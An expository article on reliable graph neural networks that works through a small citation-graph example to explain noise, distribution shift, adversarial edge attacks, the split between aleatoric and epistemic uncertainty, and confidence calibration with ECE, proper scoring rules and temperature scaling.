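# Uncertainty estimation and training objectives for reliable graph neural networks

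## What graph neural networks do and what makes them fail

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network for data that form a graph, which is a set of things (*nodes*) and the links between them (*edges*). In a citation network the nodes are papers and the edges are citations, in a molecule they are atoms and chemical bonds, and in a payment system they are accounts and transfers. People use GNNs to sort papers by subject, predict whether a compound is toxic and flag accounts that look fraudulent. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) describes GNNs as the default choice for relational data like these.

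An adjacency matrix $\mathbf{A}$ has an entry for each pair of nodes, which is 1 if they share an edge and 0 if not. A feature matrix $\mathbf{X}$ holds one row of numbers per node, for instance the word counts of a paper's abstract. The labels $Y$ are the answers the network should learn to give. In a node-level task, every node has its own label, such as the subject of a paper. In a graph-level task, the whole graph has one label, such as whether a molecule is toxic.

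### Message passing on four nodes

Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight earlier models were versions of one scheme, message passing. Each node $v$ starts with its features as its representation $h_v$. In every round the network computes a message from each neighbour $u$, adds the messages up, and updates the node with the sum:

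$$m_v = \sum_{u \in N(v)} M(h_v, h_u, e_{uv}), \qquad h_v^{\text{new}} = U(h_v, m_v)$$

Here $N(v)$ is the set of $v$'s neighbours, $e_{uv}$ holds any features of the edge, and $M$ and $U$ are learned functions that may differ between rounds. Each round is one layer of the network, so a two-layer network gives each node information from up to two edges away. For a graph-level task, a readout function then pools all the node representations into one.

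The graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced, is simple enough to compute by hand. Its layer is

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\tilde{A}\tilde{D}^{-1/2}H^{(l)}W^{(l)}\right)$$

where $\tilde{A}$ is the adjacency matrix with an edge from every node to itself, $\tilde{D}$ holds the resulting edge counts $d$, $W$ is a matrix of learned weights and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. In words, each node takes a weighted sum over itself and its neighbours, and the weight between nodes $i$ and $j$ is $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$.

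Take four papers on diabetes, with edges A–B, B–C and C–D. A and B are about type 1 diabetes, C and D about type 2. Each paper has a single feature: how often its abstract mentions type 1, minus how often it mentions type 2. The values are 1, 2, −2 and −4. The edge counts, including each node's edge to itself, are 2, 3, 3 and 2. The weight between A and B is therefore $1/\sqrt{6} \approx 0.408$, as is the weight between C and D, and the weight between B and C is 1/3. The sums are:

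- A: ½·1 + 0.408·2 = 1.32
- B: 0.408·1 + ⅓·2 + ⅓·(−2) = 0.41
- C: ⅓·2 + ⅓·(−2) + 0.408·(−4) = −1.63
- D: 0.408·(−2) + ½·(−4) = −2.82

Let the learned weights be $W = (1, -1)$ and leave out $\sigma$, since this one layer is also the output. Paper A then has raw scores, called logits, of 1.32 for type 1 and −1.32 for type 2. The softmax function turns the logits $z_k$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total: $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The network predicts type 1 for A with probability 0.93, type 1 for B with 0.69, type 2 for C with 0.96, and type 2 for D with more than 0.99. All four predictions are right. The probability of the predicted class is the network's *confidence*, and it is lowest for B, whose neighbours disagree.

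Training sets the weights $W$. Kipf and Welling minimise the cross-entropy over the labelled nodes. Each node contributes $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the node's labelled class. This loss is 0.07 for node A and 0.37 for node B, so B has more influence on the next adjustment of $W$. The training objective is the quantity that training minimises, including any extra weighting and penalties.

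Only labelled nodes enter that sum, and there may be very few of them. Kipf and Welling used 20 labelled papers per class, so they had 60 labels for PubMed, a citation network of 19,717 diabetes papers in three classes. The network still used the other papers in training by passing their features along the edges. In this setting, called *transductive*, the training graph already includes the test nodes, but without their labels. In the *inductive* setting, the test nodes or graphs appear only after training, as new accounts and molecules do. Bahi warns that a network can score well in the transductive setting even if it has in effect memorised positions in one graph.

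So few labels can suffice because papers tend to cite papers on the same subject. The share of edges that join nodes of the same class is the graph's *homophily*. In the example it is 2/3, since only the edge B–C joins different classes. Averaging over neighbours strengthens the signal they share when homophily is high, but tends to blur the classes together when it is low (a *heterophilic* graph). Homophily alone does not determine how well a GNN performs. If type 1 papers cited only type 2 papers and vice versa, a paper's neighbours would still reveal its type, and Bahi notes that standard GNNs handle some heterophilic graphs well.

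### Noise, shift and attack

Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Recent Advances in Reliable Deep Graph Learning*, sort the causes of failure into inherent noise, distribution shift and adversarial attack. They write noise as errors on top of the true data:

$$\mathcal{D} = (\mathbf{A} + \epsilon_a,\ \mathbf{X} + \epsilon_x,\ Y + \epsilon_y)$$

The plus signs are partly shorthand, since an error in $\mathbf{A}$ is an extra or missing edge and an error in a class label is a wrong class. A companion survey, *A Survey of Trustworthy Graph Learning* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022), places these errors specifically in the training set, but they can also occur in test data.

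Li, Xiong and Hooi (2023), in *GraphCleaner*, found real labelling errors in PubMed by training a detector to compare each paper's label with the labels and predictions in its neighbourhood. It caught an abstract about severe hypoglycaemia in children with insulin-dependent diabetes, another name for type 1, which the data set labels as type 2. At least 6.91% of PubMed was mislabelled or ambiguous, and removing those papers raised measured performance from 86.71% to 89.11%. Some apparent model errors were therefore label errors. The gain probably overstates their effect a little, because the detector uses a classifier's own predictions, and removing papers whose labels disagree with those predictions tends to raise the score even if the labels are correct.

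A wrong label affects the model through the training objective. If paper A were labelled "type 2", its cross-entropy would rise from 0.07 to 2.70. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits is the predicted probabilities minus the label (1 for the labelled class, 0 for the other). With the right label, this gradient has a size of 0.07 in each logit. The wrong label reverses its sign and increases its size to 0.93, about fourteen times as large. All four papers share the same $W$, so the resulting update also changes the scores of B, C and D.

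Wrong features and wrong edges affect predictions more directly, through message passing. The table gives the probability of the correct class for each paper on the clean graph, with D's feature wrongly recorded as +4 instead of −4, and with correct features but a wrong edge added between A and D. The weights $W$ are the same in all three cases.

| Paper (true class) | Clean graph | D's feature wrong | Extra edge A–D |
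|---|---|---|---|
| A (type 1) | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| B (type 1) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| C (type 2) | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| D (type 2) | >0.99 | 0.09 | 0.97 |

The bad feature ruins the prediction for C, although C's own abstract is unchanged. A second layer would carry the error to B, and a third would carry it to A. The bad edge flips the prediction for A. It also slightly shifts the predictions for B and C, which gained no edges, because A and D now have more neighbours and the weights on their existing edges shrink. Li, Wu and colleagues give this spread between nodes as the reason methods developed for images and text need changes before they work on graphs.

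Distribution shift involves no errors. The training data may be perfectly accurate and still differ from what the network meets in use:

$$P_{\text{train}}(\mathcal{G}, Y) \neq P_{\text{test}}(\mathcal{G}, Y)$$

where $\mathcal{G} = (\mathbf{A}, \mathbf{X})$ is the graph with its features. The inputs may change while the rule that links them to labels stays the same (covariate shift), the classes may become more or less frequent (label shift), or new classes may appear. In the diabetes example, a batch of older abstracts that write "insulin-dependent" where newer ones write "type 1" would have a feature near zero, and weights that worked well before would be of little use.

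This problem comes up constantly in drug discovery, because chemists want predictions about compounds unlike the ones already tested. A molecule's core framework is called its *scaffold*. As *Variational Quantum Attention for Molecular Graph Learning* (2026) explains, splitting a data set randomly can put closely related molecules with the same scaffold in both the training and test sets, which makes the test too easy. A scaffold split keeps all molecules with the same scaffold in the same set.

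Akula, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Label Alignment*, trained a GCN under both kinds of split, with training and test sets of equal size. They measured ROC-AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where guessing gives 0.5. On BBBP, a data set on whether compounds cross from the blood into the brain, the score was 0.93 with the random split and 0.65 with the scaffold split. The score was lower with the scaffold split on five of the six data sets and higher on the sixth, where it rose from 0.72 to 0.76. Each GCN figure comes from a single untuned run, and some test sets have fewer than 200 molecules, so the small differences mean little, but a drop of 0.28 is harder to attribute to chance. Simple classifiers given only a summary of the graph's structure, or only its averaged node features, also scored about 0.20 lower on BBBP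 with the scaffold split. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from the shift and would affect any model, with or without message passing.

Whether label noise or feature shift does more harm depends on the amount of each. *From Phase Transition to Systemic Failure* (2026) varied the two separately over 410 runs on synthetic homophilic graphs, where the task was to predict a number for each node. Prediction error stayed fairly stable until the label noise ratio reached about 50%. Under extreme feature shift, the mean squared error on test data grew by a factor of 48 to 316, depending on the model. Because these results compare moderate noise with extreme shift, they do not show that shift is generally worse. They do suggest that GNNs can average out a good deal of label noise when the label errors are scattered.

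An adversarial attack is not scattered. Li, Wu and colleagues define it as the search for the most harmful graph among those that look almost the same as the original:

$$\mathcal{G}^{\ast} = \arg\max_{\mathcal{G}'}\ \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{G}', Y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{G}' \approx \mathcal{G}$$

where $\mathcal{G}'$ runs over altered versions of the graph and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, for instance the cross-entropy. The sign $\approx$ stands for a limit on the change, and Bahi writes it as an explicit budget. Suppose an attacker wants the network to misclassify paper A and may add or delete one edge. There are six options. Deleting B–C, C–D or A–B leaves the probability of the correct class at 0.95, 0.93 or 0.88. Adding B–D gives 0.92, adding A–C gives 0.70, and adding A–D gives 0.34. If a random error changed one edge, it would have a one in six chance of flipping A. The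 attacker simply picks A–D. Average performance under noise therefore says little about performance under attack, even when the size of the change is the same.

Fraud is the standard real-world case. *Enhancing Graph Neural Network-based Fraud Detectors against Camouflaged Fraudsters* (Dou, Liu et al., 2020) describes fraudsters who post ordinary reviews or connect to reputable users, so that most of their neighbours are honest. The averaging step then makes the fraudsters look honest too. *SCFCRC* (2025) describes the same behaviour as a break with homophily. *Grad* (2025), which includes tests on the payment platform WeChat Pay, reports that fraudsters also disguise their features, imitating the behavioural data that platforms collect until their key characteristics closely match those of ordinary users.

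These fraudsters fit the formal definition only loosely. They can rarely compute the network's loss, and they can add links from their own accounts but cannot delete links between other people's accounts. Bahi points out that many published attacks assume a freedom to rewrite edges that a real adversary may not have. The formula is best read as a worst case. Real attackers do less damage per edge, though they can make repeated attempts.

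### Two meanings of reliability

A network is more reliable if it makes fewer errors or if it flags the predictions that may be wrong. In a clinic, a network that errs on 10% of cases but flags nearly all of those errors may be more useful than one that errs on 5% and flags none, provided that the first does not also flag half of its correct predictions.

Training objectives mainly aim to reduce errors, for example by giving less weight to suspicious labels or adding attacked graphs to the training data. Cleaning the data and changing the architecture have the same aim. Uncertainty estimates mainly show how far to trust each prediction, whether the doubt comes from noise in the data (aleatoric uncertainty) or from what the model has not learned (epistemic uncertainty). Li, Wu and colleagues call uncertainty estimation a complementary approach, because a user can reject the predictions with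 high uncertainty and keep the rest.

The softmax probability takes the least computation of the available signals, but it can fail, as the example of the four papers shows. Suppose a person checks every prediction whose confidence is below 0.70. After the extra edge A–D is added, the network assigns A to type 2 with a confidence of 0.66, so the person catches the mistake but also checks B, which is correct. After the error in D's feature, the network is wrong about C with a confidence of 0.96 and about D with a confidence of 0.91. The person misses both mistakes and checks only B, which the network classified correctly.

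## Uncertainty that more data can remove and uncertainty it cannot

A softmax probability does not show why a network is unsure. Suppose a network gives a diabetes paper 50% for type 1 and 50% for type 2. The paper may cover both types equally, in which case experts would also disagree about its label. Or the label may be clear to any expert, but the network has seen too few similar papers. More labelled papers would help in the second case but not the first. *Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) notes that the softmax output reflects only the total of the two kinds of uncertainty.

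The two kinds of uncertainty are usually called *aleatoric* (from chance) and *epistemic* (from lack of knowledge). *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is the standard introduction to them. For example, tossing a coin repeatedly reduces the epistemic uncertainty about whether it is fair, but the aleatoric uncertainty about the next toss of a fair coin remains.

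### Splitting the entropy

To separate the two kinds, one needs several plausible predictions for the same node, for instance from networks trained from different random starts (a later section covers the ways of getting them). Let $\theta$ be the class probabilities from one such network. Their entropy, $H(\theta) = -\sum_k \theta_k \ln \theta_k$, is 0 if the network is certain and reaches $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ for an even split between two classes. Damke and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Linear Opinion Pooling for Uncertainty Quantification on Graphs*, use the standard definitions:

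$$\text{total} = H(\mathbb{E}[\theta]), \qquad \text{aleatoric} = \mathbb{E}[H(\theta)], \qquad \text{epistemic} = \text{total} - \text{aleatoric}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the networks. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the mean prediction, and aleatoric uncertainty is the mean of the separate entropies. The difference is zero if all the networks agree and grows as they move apart. It equals the mutual information between the label and the choice of network, which is how much one would expect to learn about the label by finding out which network is right.

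| Predictions of two networks | Mean | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 and 50/50 | 50/50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 95/5 and 5/95 | 50/50 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.49 |

The mean prediction is the same in both rows. The separate predictions show that the networks in the lower row make confident predictions that contradict each other, so more data might resolve the disagreement.

### Do noise, shift and attack fit the two kinds?

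Li and colleagues use this distinction to put noise, distribution shift and adversarial attack in one framework. They treat inherent noise as the main source of aleatoric uncertainty, because it would remain even with infinite samples. They treat shift and attack as sources of epistemic uncertainty, because training on samples from other domains or on attacked graphs can reduce it. If they are right, existing methods of uncertainty estimation can help detect outliers, unfamiliar inputs and adversarial samples.

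The claim about noise is right if "more samples" means more records from the same source with the same error rate. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification on Graph Learning*, count label errors, feature errors and missing edges as aleatoric for this reason. But people can also repair records. In the earlier example, deleting the incorrect edge between papers A and D raises A's probability of the correct class from 0.34 back to 0.93 without adding any papers. Li and colleagues themselves review networks that learn to prune irrelevant edges and methods that correct labels using random walks over the graph. In a real case, a detector trained on PubMed itself found the labelling errors in that dataset.

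Label noise may affect only the training data. Suppose annotators flip 10% of labels at random. A network that fits those labels well will give even an obvious type 1 paper only a 90% chance of being type 1, with an entropy of 0.33. The paper's true type is clear, and anyone who knew the flip rate could correct the probability. Knowing the flip rate would not remove the uncertainty about a paper that really is about both types. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out that researchers use "aleatoric" both for the entropy of the process that generates training data and for the entropy of the data used in evaluation, and these can differ.

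Scattered label errors can look like epistemic uncertainty. If there are only 60 labels, one wrong label may shift the weights noticeably, so networks trained on different sets of 60 will make different predictions. Much of that variation averages out with 6,000 labels.

Under distribution shift, whether more data can reduce uncertainty depends on where the data come from. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a small construction. Every training input has $X = 0$, where the label is a fair coin flip. At $X = 1$ the label equals a hidden bit $J$, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and does not affect the labels at $X = 0$. The uncertainty in predicting the label at $X = 1$ is $\ln 2$, and all of it is epistemic because knowing $J$ would remove it. More training data cannot reduce this uncertainty, because observations at $X = 0$ carry no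 information about $J$, but a single observation at $X = 1$ removes it.

More data may also fail to help when examples from the new region are rare. If one training example in 10,000 comes from $X = 1$, a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none. Drug discovery can present a similar problem. Another million measurements on familiar scaffolds may reveal little about a new scaffold, while a handful on the new one could reveal a lot. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can remove and a part that requires data from elsewhere.

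None of this directly contradicts Li and colleagues, since they have data from new domains in mind. But they apply different standards to noise and shift, because they consider only more data from the same source when judging whether noise is reducible, and consider data from a new source when judging shift. Shift of Young's kind is as irreducible as noise if only data from the same source count. If any new information counts, much noise is reducible too, because someone can recheck the labels and measure the features again.

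*JUCAL* (2026) provides a better basis for the mapping. It describes aleatoric uncertainty as what would remain for someone who knew the true distribution of labels given the inputs. That person would have no extra difficulty with an unfamiliar scaffold, but might be unable to recover a label from a corrupted feature. Under this description, shift is epistemic and feature noise is aleatoric. Errors confined to the training labels still do not fit, because someone who knew the true distribution would not need those labels.

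Attacks fit the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty worst. The wrong value for paper D's feature, which misled the network about C, could be a mistake or an attack. If a clerk mistyped the number, the error is inherent noise, which Li and colleagues treat as a source of aleatoric uncertainty. If a fraudster entered the same number on purpose, it is an attack, which they treat as a source of epistemic uncertainty. The network receives the same graph in both cases, so every uncertainty estimate computed from that graph will also be the same.

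Unlike a clerk, an attacker may also hide the change. Li and colleagues describe attacks that add malicious nodes while preserving the graph's homophily, so the surroundings of the attacked node may look ordinary. Several plausible networks may then agree on the wrong answer. Two networks that both give 95% to the wrong class have an epistemic uncertainty of zero and a total of only 0.20. Training on attacked graphs may well reduce such errors, but that does not imply that the network was uncertain beforehand. (Attackers can also target the confidence itself, which a later section covers.)

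Entropy formulas in general have this limit because they compare predictions only with one another. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) adds a separate term for the distance between the model and reality. One can rarely calculate this term, because that generally requires knowing the true distribution.

### A node whose neighbours disagree

If a paper's neighbours split evenly between type 1 and type 2, one method classifies the resulting uncertainty as aleatoric, while a closely related method classifies it as epistemic.

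*Graph Posterior Network* (Stadler, Charpentier and colleagues, 2021) introduced GPN, a model that converts each node's own features into a count for each class, as if it had observed that many labelled examples. It then averages the counts over the surrounding nodes, giving closer ones more weight. The averaged counts define a Dirichlet distribution over possible class probabilities. Its mean is each class's share of the counts, and it narrows as the total count grows.

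Suppose a node's prediction depends only on two equally weighted neighbours, one with counts of 95 and 5 for two classes and the other with counts of 5 and 95. GPN averages the counts to 50 and 50, which leaves little doubt that the odds are even, roughly as if a coin had landed heads 50 times in 100 tosses. Damke and Hüllermeier average the two distributions instead of the counts, a rule called linear opinion pooling. The result has two peaks, one near 95/5 and one near 5/95, much like the two contradictory networks above.

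| Rule for combining the neighbours | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the counts (GPN) | 0.69 | 0.69 | <0.01 |
| Average the distributions (linear opinion pooling) | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.50 |

Stadler and colleagues intended this result. One of their three axioms is that a node's aleatoric uncertainty should be higher when its neighbours' predictions conflict more, because they consider such conflict irreducible. They measure epistemic uncertainty by the total count instead of the entropy difference, but the result is the same, because the total here is 100 whether or not the neighbours agree. When they rewired a random fraction of edges, aleatoric uncertainty rose in every model they tested, while GPN's average epistemic uncertainty stayed constant. GPN's results follow largely from averaging counts, so they are not independent evidence that conflict is irreducible.

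Damke and Hüllermeier ask what would happen to the conflict if the graph grew. In node classification the data points are nodes, so more data means a larger graph. If the node gains no new neighbours, the conflict stays, and it is reasonable for GPN to treat the uncertainty as aleatoric. If the node keeps gaining neighbours and the graph is homophilic, most of the new ones will share its class and eventually outweigh the misleading one, so the uncertainty was epistemic.

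They think growing neighbourhoods are more common in practice. In the Barabási–Albert model, a standard model of how citation and social networks grow, a node's expected number of neighbours rises with the square root of the graph's size. A paper with two neighbours would have about 20 after the graph grew a hundredfold. Atoms do not gain bonds as a molecule grows, but people usually want to classify the whole molecule rather than its individual atoms.

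This argument is good for an ordinary paper with one citation to the wrong field, but weaker for a paper that covers both types, because its new neighbours may keep splitting evenly between them. The number of neighbours helps distinguish these cases, but neither rule uses it. Under both rules the weights add up to 1, so one neighbour of each type gives the same result as a hundred similar neighbours of each type.

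SocNL, an earlier method that Chen and colleagues describe, adds the neighbours' labels to a node's starting counts. With a starting count of one per class, the epistemic uncertainty is 0.11 when the neighbours' labels are split 1–1 and 0.002 when they are split 100–100. This seems closer to the desired behaviour, although the method also assumes that the neighbours' labels are informative and consistent.

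GPN and linear opinion pooling both rely on homophily. Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Heterophilic Graphs Through the Lens of Information Theory*, report that most uncertainty methods for graphs also rely on it and perform worse on heterophilic graphs. For example, if survey papers were a separate class and always cited the other two types equally, an even split among a paper's neighbours would be good evidence that it was a survey, not a reason to doubt its class.

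Damke and Hüllermeier also compared the rules on six citation and co-purchase networks by discarding the most uncertain predictions and measuring accuracy on the rest. Their method matched or beat GPN at almost all rejection rates. This supports the method's usefulness more than its interpretation of conflict, because uncertainty scores can identify likely errors without correctly separating out the uncertainty that more data would remove. In *Rethinking Epistemic Uncertainty in Node Classification Through Information Growth*, Meneghini, Ferrini and colleagues (2026) object that both sides set their rules on a single fixed graph, which cannot settle the question. They test the methods on growing graphs instead, and a later section gives the results.

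### A node with no neighbours

If we add a fifth paper, E, with a feature of 0 and no recorded citations to the four diabetes papers, its logits are zero and its prediction is 50/50 for any weights $W$, because the network in that example has no constant term. Every network of this design therefore makes the same prediction for E, and the formula classifies all the uncertainty as aleatoric, or irreducible. But if someone finds a citation between E and D, which is about type 2, the network predicts type 2 for E with a confidence of 0.96, so one new edge removes most of that uncertainty.

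Chen and colleagues would still call the original doubt aleatoric, because collecting more papers does not supply E's missing edges. But it could also be called epistemic, because someone can look up E's reference list. *JUCAL* notes that one can reduce even aleatoric uncertainty in practice by reformulating the problem, for example by measuring additional features. The label seems to depend on whether the list is available. An account that has never made a transfer, by contrast, has no missing edges to find yet.

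GPN treats nodes without neighbours differently. Under another of its axioms, their predictions should depend only on their own features, and uncertainty should be higher the less those features resemble the training data. When the features are extremely unlike those in training, GPN falls back to a count of one per class, which makes every possible set of class probabilities equally plausible. When Stadler and colleagues ranked the papers in CoraML, a citation network, by epistemic uncertainty, 78 of the top 100 lay outside the network's largest connected component. This is sensible behaviour for a warning signal, whether or not the uncertainty is classed as epistemic.

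### Whether the division holds up

The entropy formula also gives an odd result for GPN's fallback. If every class probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, total uncertainty is 0.69, of which 0.50 is aleatoric and 0.19 epistemic. Complete ignorance therefore gets a lower epistemic score than the 95/5 and 5/95 predictions, where only two possibilities remain. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* describes the extreme case, in which two models remain and each is certain of the opposite answer. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between the models, but close to its minimum if it means the number of models that remain possible.

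Damke and Hüllermeier suspect that this oddity affected their own results. When they used the entropy difference to decide which nodes to discard, accuracy fell at high rejection rates on three of the six networks, possibly because some nodes the model knew little about received low scores. They also removed some classes from CoraML's training labels and tested how well each score identified the nodes of those classes. Their method's aleatoric score had a ROC-AUC of 0.89 and its epistemic score 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. In the better version of GPN, both scores reached about 0.86. Unfamiliar classes are a form of distribution shift, so the mapping of Li and colleagues implies that the epistemic score should do best. *Position* (2026) cites three studies outside the graph literature in which aleatoric scores also detected unfamiliar data better than epistemic scores.

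The aleatoric and epistemic scores may not measure separate things. ICLR Blogposts cites a comparison of twelve methods in which the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that, with finite data, the entropy difference only estimates how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove, and that this estimate can be very inaccurate. Two networks may both predict 50/50 because they lack the same information, as they do for paper E. Wang and colleagues keep the standard division but add a separate component for uncertainty caused by shift, and warn that subtracting one score from another is no longer meaningful when this component is present.

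Researchers commonly define epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that more training data would remove, and measure it by mutual information. In Young's construction, the mutual information is $\ln 2$ but training data remove none of it, so no classification of uncertainty can satisfy both the definition and the measure in every case.

Sale and others still defend the division in a 2026 paper, quoted by Alamri and colleagues, that attributes its alleged failures to "flaws of particular mathematical frameworks". That is a fair reply to the oddity of the entropy formula, since a better measure might avoid it. It addresses the case of the missing citations less completely, because the disagreement there is about what people could find out. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) makes the same point in general terms, arguing that whether uncertainty is reducible depends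 heavily on what one counts as knowledge.

The distinction is probably most useful to someone running a GNN when it is tied to a specific action, such as labeling more nodes from the same graph, checking suspicious labels and edges, looking up missing links, or collecting data from the new domain. A high epistemic score alone is not enough to determine which of these would help.

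## Making confidence match accuracy

Someone who checks only the predictions with a confidence below 0.70 is assuming that the rest are right at least 70% of the time. That is safe if the network is *calibrated*, meaning that its confidence matches the rate at which it is right:

$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class, $y$ the true class and $\hat{p}$ the confidence. If a calibrated network makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 of them are correct. An under-confident network is right more often than its confidence implies, and an over-confident one less often.

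A single prediction is either right or wrong, so one can only measure calibration over groups. The usual measure, the *expected calibration error* (ECE), sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where bin $B_m$ holds $|B_m|$ of the $N$ predictions, acc is the share of them that are correct and conf is their mean confidence.

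Suppose a network sorts 100 diabetes papers into type 1 and type 2. Its confidence is 0.90 on 60 of them, and it gets 57 right (95%). Its confidence is 0.60 on the other 40, and it gets 30 right (75%). The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09, all of it from under-confidence.

The network is right on 87 of the 100 papers, so simply replacing every confidence with 0.87 removes this error. The ECE is then zero, but the confidences no longer indicate which 13 papers the network got wrong. Teixeira, Jalaian and Ribeiro (2019) point out in *Are Graph Neural Networks Miscalibrated?* that even a classifier that guesses at random from the class frequencies is perfectly calibrated.

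### Scores that a constant cannot fool

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the cross-entropy loss used in training, averaged over the predictions. It is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. If a prediction is right with probability $q$ and the forecaster states $p$, the expected NLL with two classes is $-q\ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p = q$. The Brier score, another proper scoring rule, is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the true label (1 for the true class, 0 for the others).

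The ROC-AUC can also measure only how well confidence separates correct predictions from wrong ones. Here it is the probability that a random correct prediction has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. Lower is better in every column below except the last.

| Confidence given to the two groups | ECE | NLL | Brier | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.60 (original) | 0.09 | 0.374 | 0.228 | 0.71 |
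| 0.87 for every paper | 0 | 0.386 | 0.226 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 and 0.75 | 0 | 0.344 | 0.207 | 0.71 |

The constant has a perfect ECE but a worse NLL than the original predictions. This is because NLL is the sum of a calibration part and a refinement part, and the refinement part depends on how well the groups separate right from wrong predictions. The original scores 0.030 on calibration and 0.344 on refinement, while the constant scores 0 and 0.386. The constant has a slightly better Brier score than the original, so two proper scoring rules can rank two flawed forecasts differently. The last row has the best score under both rules.

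ECE can also be low when the predictions that matter are badly calibrated. Teixeira and colleagues trained a GCN on part of the social network Friendster, where it reached 35% accuracy on four classes. After calibration its ECE was 4.3%, because most of its predictions were close to guesses and had suitably low confidence. Among predictions with confidence above 50%, the ECE was 17.1%. ECE also depends on the binning. Researchers use 10, 15 or 20 bins, with either equal widths or equal numbers of nodes, so ECE figures from different papers are hard to compare.

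### One temperature for the whole graph

*Temperature scaling* divides all logits by one positive number $T$ before the softmax. A temperature below 1 raises confidence and a temperature above 1 lowers it, while the predicted class stays the same. One chooses the $T$ that minimises the NLL on labelled nodes held out from training, because a network is often right about nearly all its training nodes, with a confidence close to 1. *GETS* (Zhuang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) explains that the ECE is unsuitable for choosing $T$ because it jumps whenever a node moves from one bin to another.

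In the example, a confidence of 0.90 corresponds to a gap of 2.20 between the two logits, and 0.60 to a gap of 0.41. The best single temperature, 0.68, raises the confidences to 0.96 and 0.65 and cuts the ECE from 0.09 to 0.05. Fully correcting both groups would require a temperature of 0.75 for the 60 papers and 0.37 for the other 40.

A single temperature cannot correct two groups whose confidence errs in opposite directions. Suppose the network has a confidence of 0.80 on all 100 papers. It gets 45 of 50 right where the neighbours support its prediction and 35 of 50 right where they conflict with it. The right temperature is 0.63 for the supported papers and 1.64 for the others. Any single temperature that helps one group harms the other, and the best choice is 1, which changes nothing. The overall ECE does not reveal the problem, because 80 of the 100 predictions are right, which matches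 the confidence of 0.80. A separate temperature for each group would give confidences of 0.90 and 0.70 and lower the NLL from 0.50 to 0.47.

*Interpretable structural temperature scaling for calibrating graph neural networks and point-cloud segmentation* (Huang, 2026) reports large errors of this kind in Computers and Photo, two networks of products that Amazon customers buy together. After temperature scaling, predictions for nodes at least three edges from any training node were still over-confident by 16 to 27 percentage points, even though it reduced the overall ECE to a few per cent at most in other tests on these networks.

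### Under-confidence and its possible causes

In the first broad test, Teixeira and colleagues found an ECE of 4% to 5% on PubMed for three kinds of GNN. On the citation network CiteSeer, it was 24% for a GCN, 30% for a graph attention network (GAT, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour) and 6% for the third kind. Temperature scaling reduced ECE to below 2% on PubMed, and to between 5% and 7% for the GCN and GAT on CiteSeer. On Friendster, no method they tried corrected the over-confidence of the most confident predictions.

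Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Be Confident! Towards Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks via Confidence Calibration*, trained GCNs and GATs on four citation networks with 20, 40 or 60 labels per class. They found the models consistently under-confident, with accuracy exceeding confidence in most bins. This surprised them because modern image classifiers tend to be over-confident. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Graph Neural Networks Miscalibrated?*, compared the two kinds of model directly. An image classifier they trained on the standard CIFAR-10 data set was over-confident, whereas their GCNs were generally under-confident on seven graphs, except for one co-author network that was already well calibrated.

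Under-confidence is less dangerous than over-confidence, but it wastes effort. In the example of the 100 papers, a person who checks every prediction with confidence below 0.70 reads 40 papers. The network is right on 75% of those 40, so a calibrated confidence would be 0.75 and the person would not check them.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Moderate Message Passing Improves Calibration*, argue that the amount of message passing determines whether a network is under-confident or over-confident. With few layers, a node collects too little information for a confident prediction. With many layers, the representations of different nodes become alike, and accuracy stalls while confidence keeps growing. Adding a third layer to a GCN made it over-confident in some cases on CiteSeer and PubMed, so the under-confidence finding applies mainly to shallow networks. Their mathematical argument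 is looser than this experiment, because a network that cannot tell the classes apart when all nodes look alike need not be confident in its predictions.

They also found that confidence rises with the number of labels. Accuracy usually rises too, so this alone does not imply over-confidence. In *WATS*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a GCN on 20% of CiteSeer's nodes, roughly 110 per class, and it was still under-confident, with an ECE of 23%.

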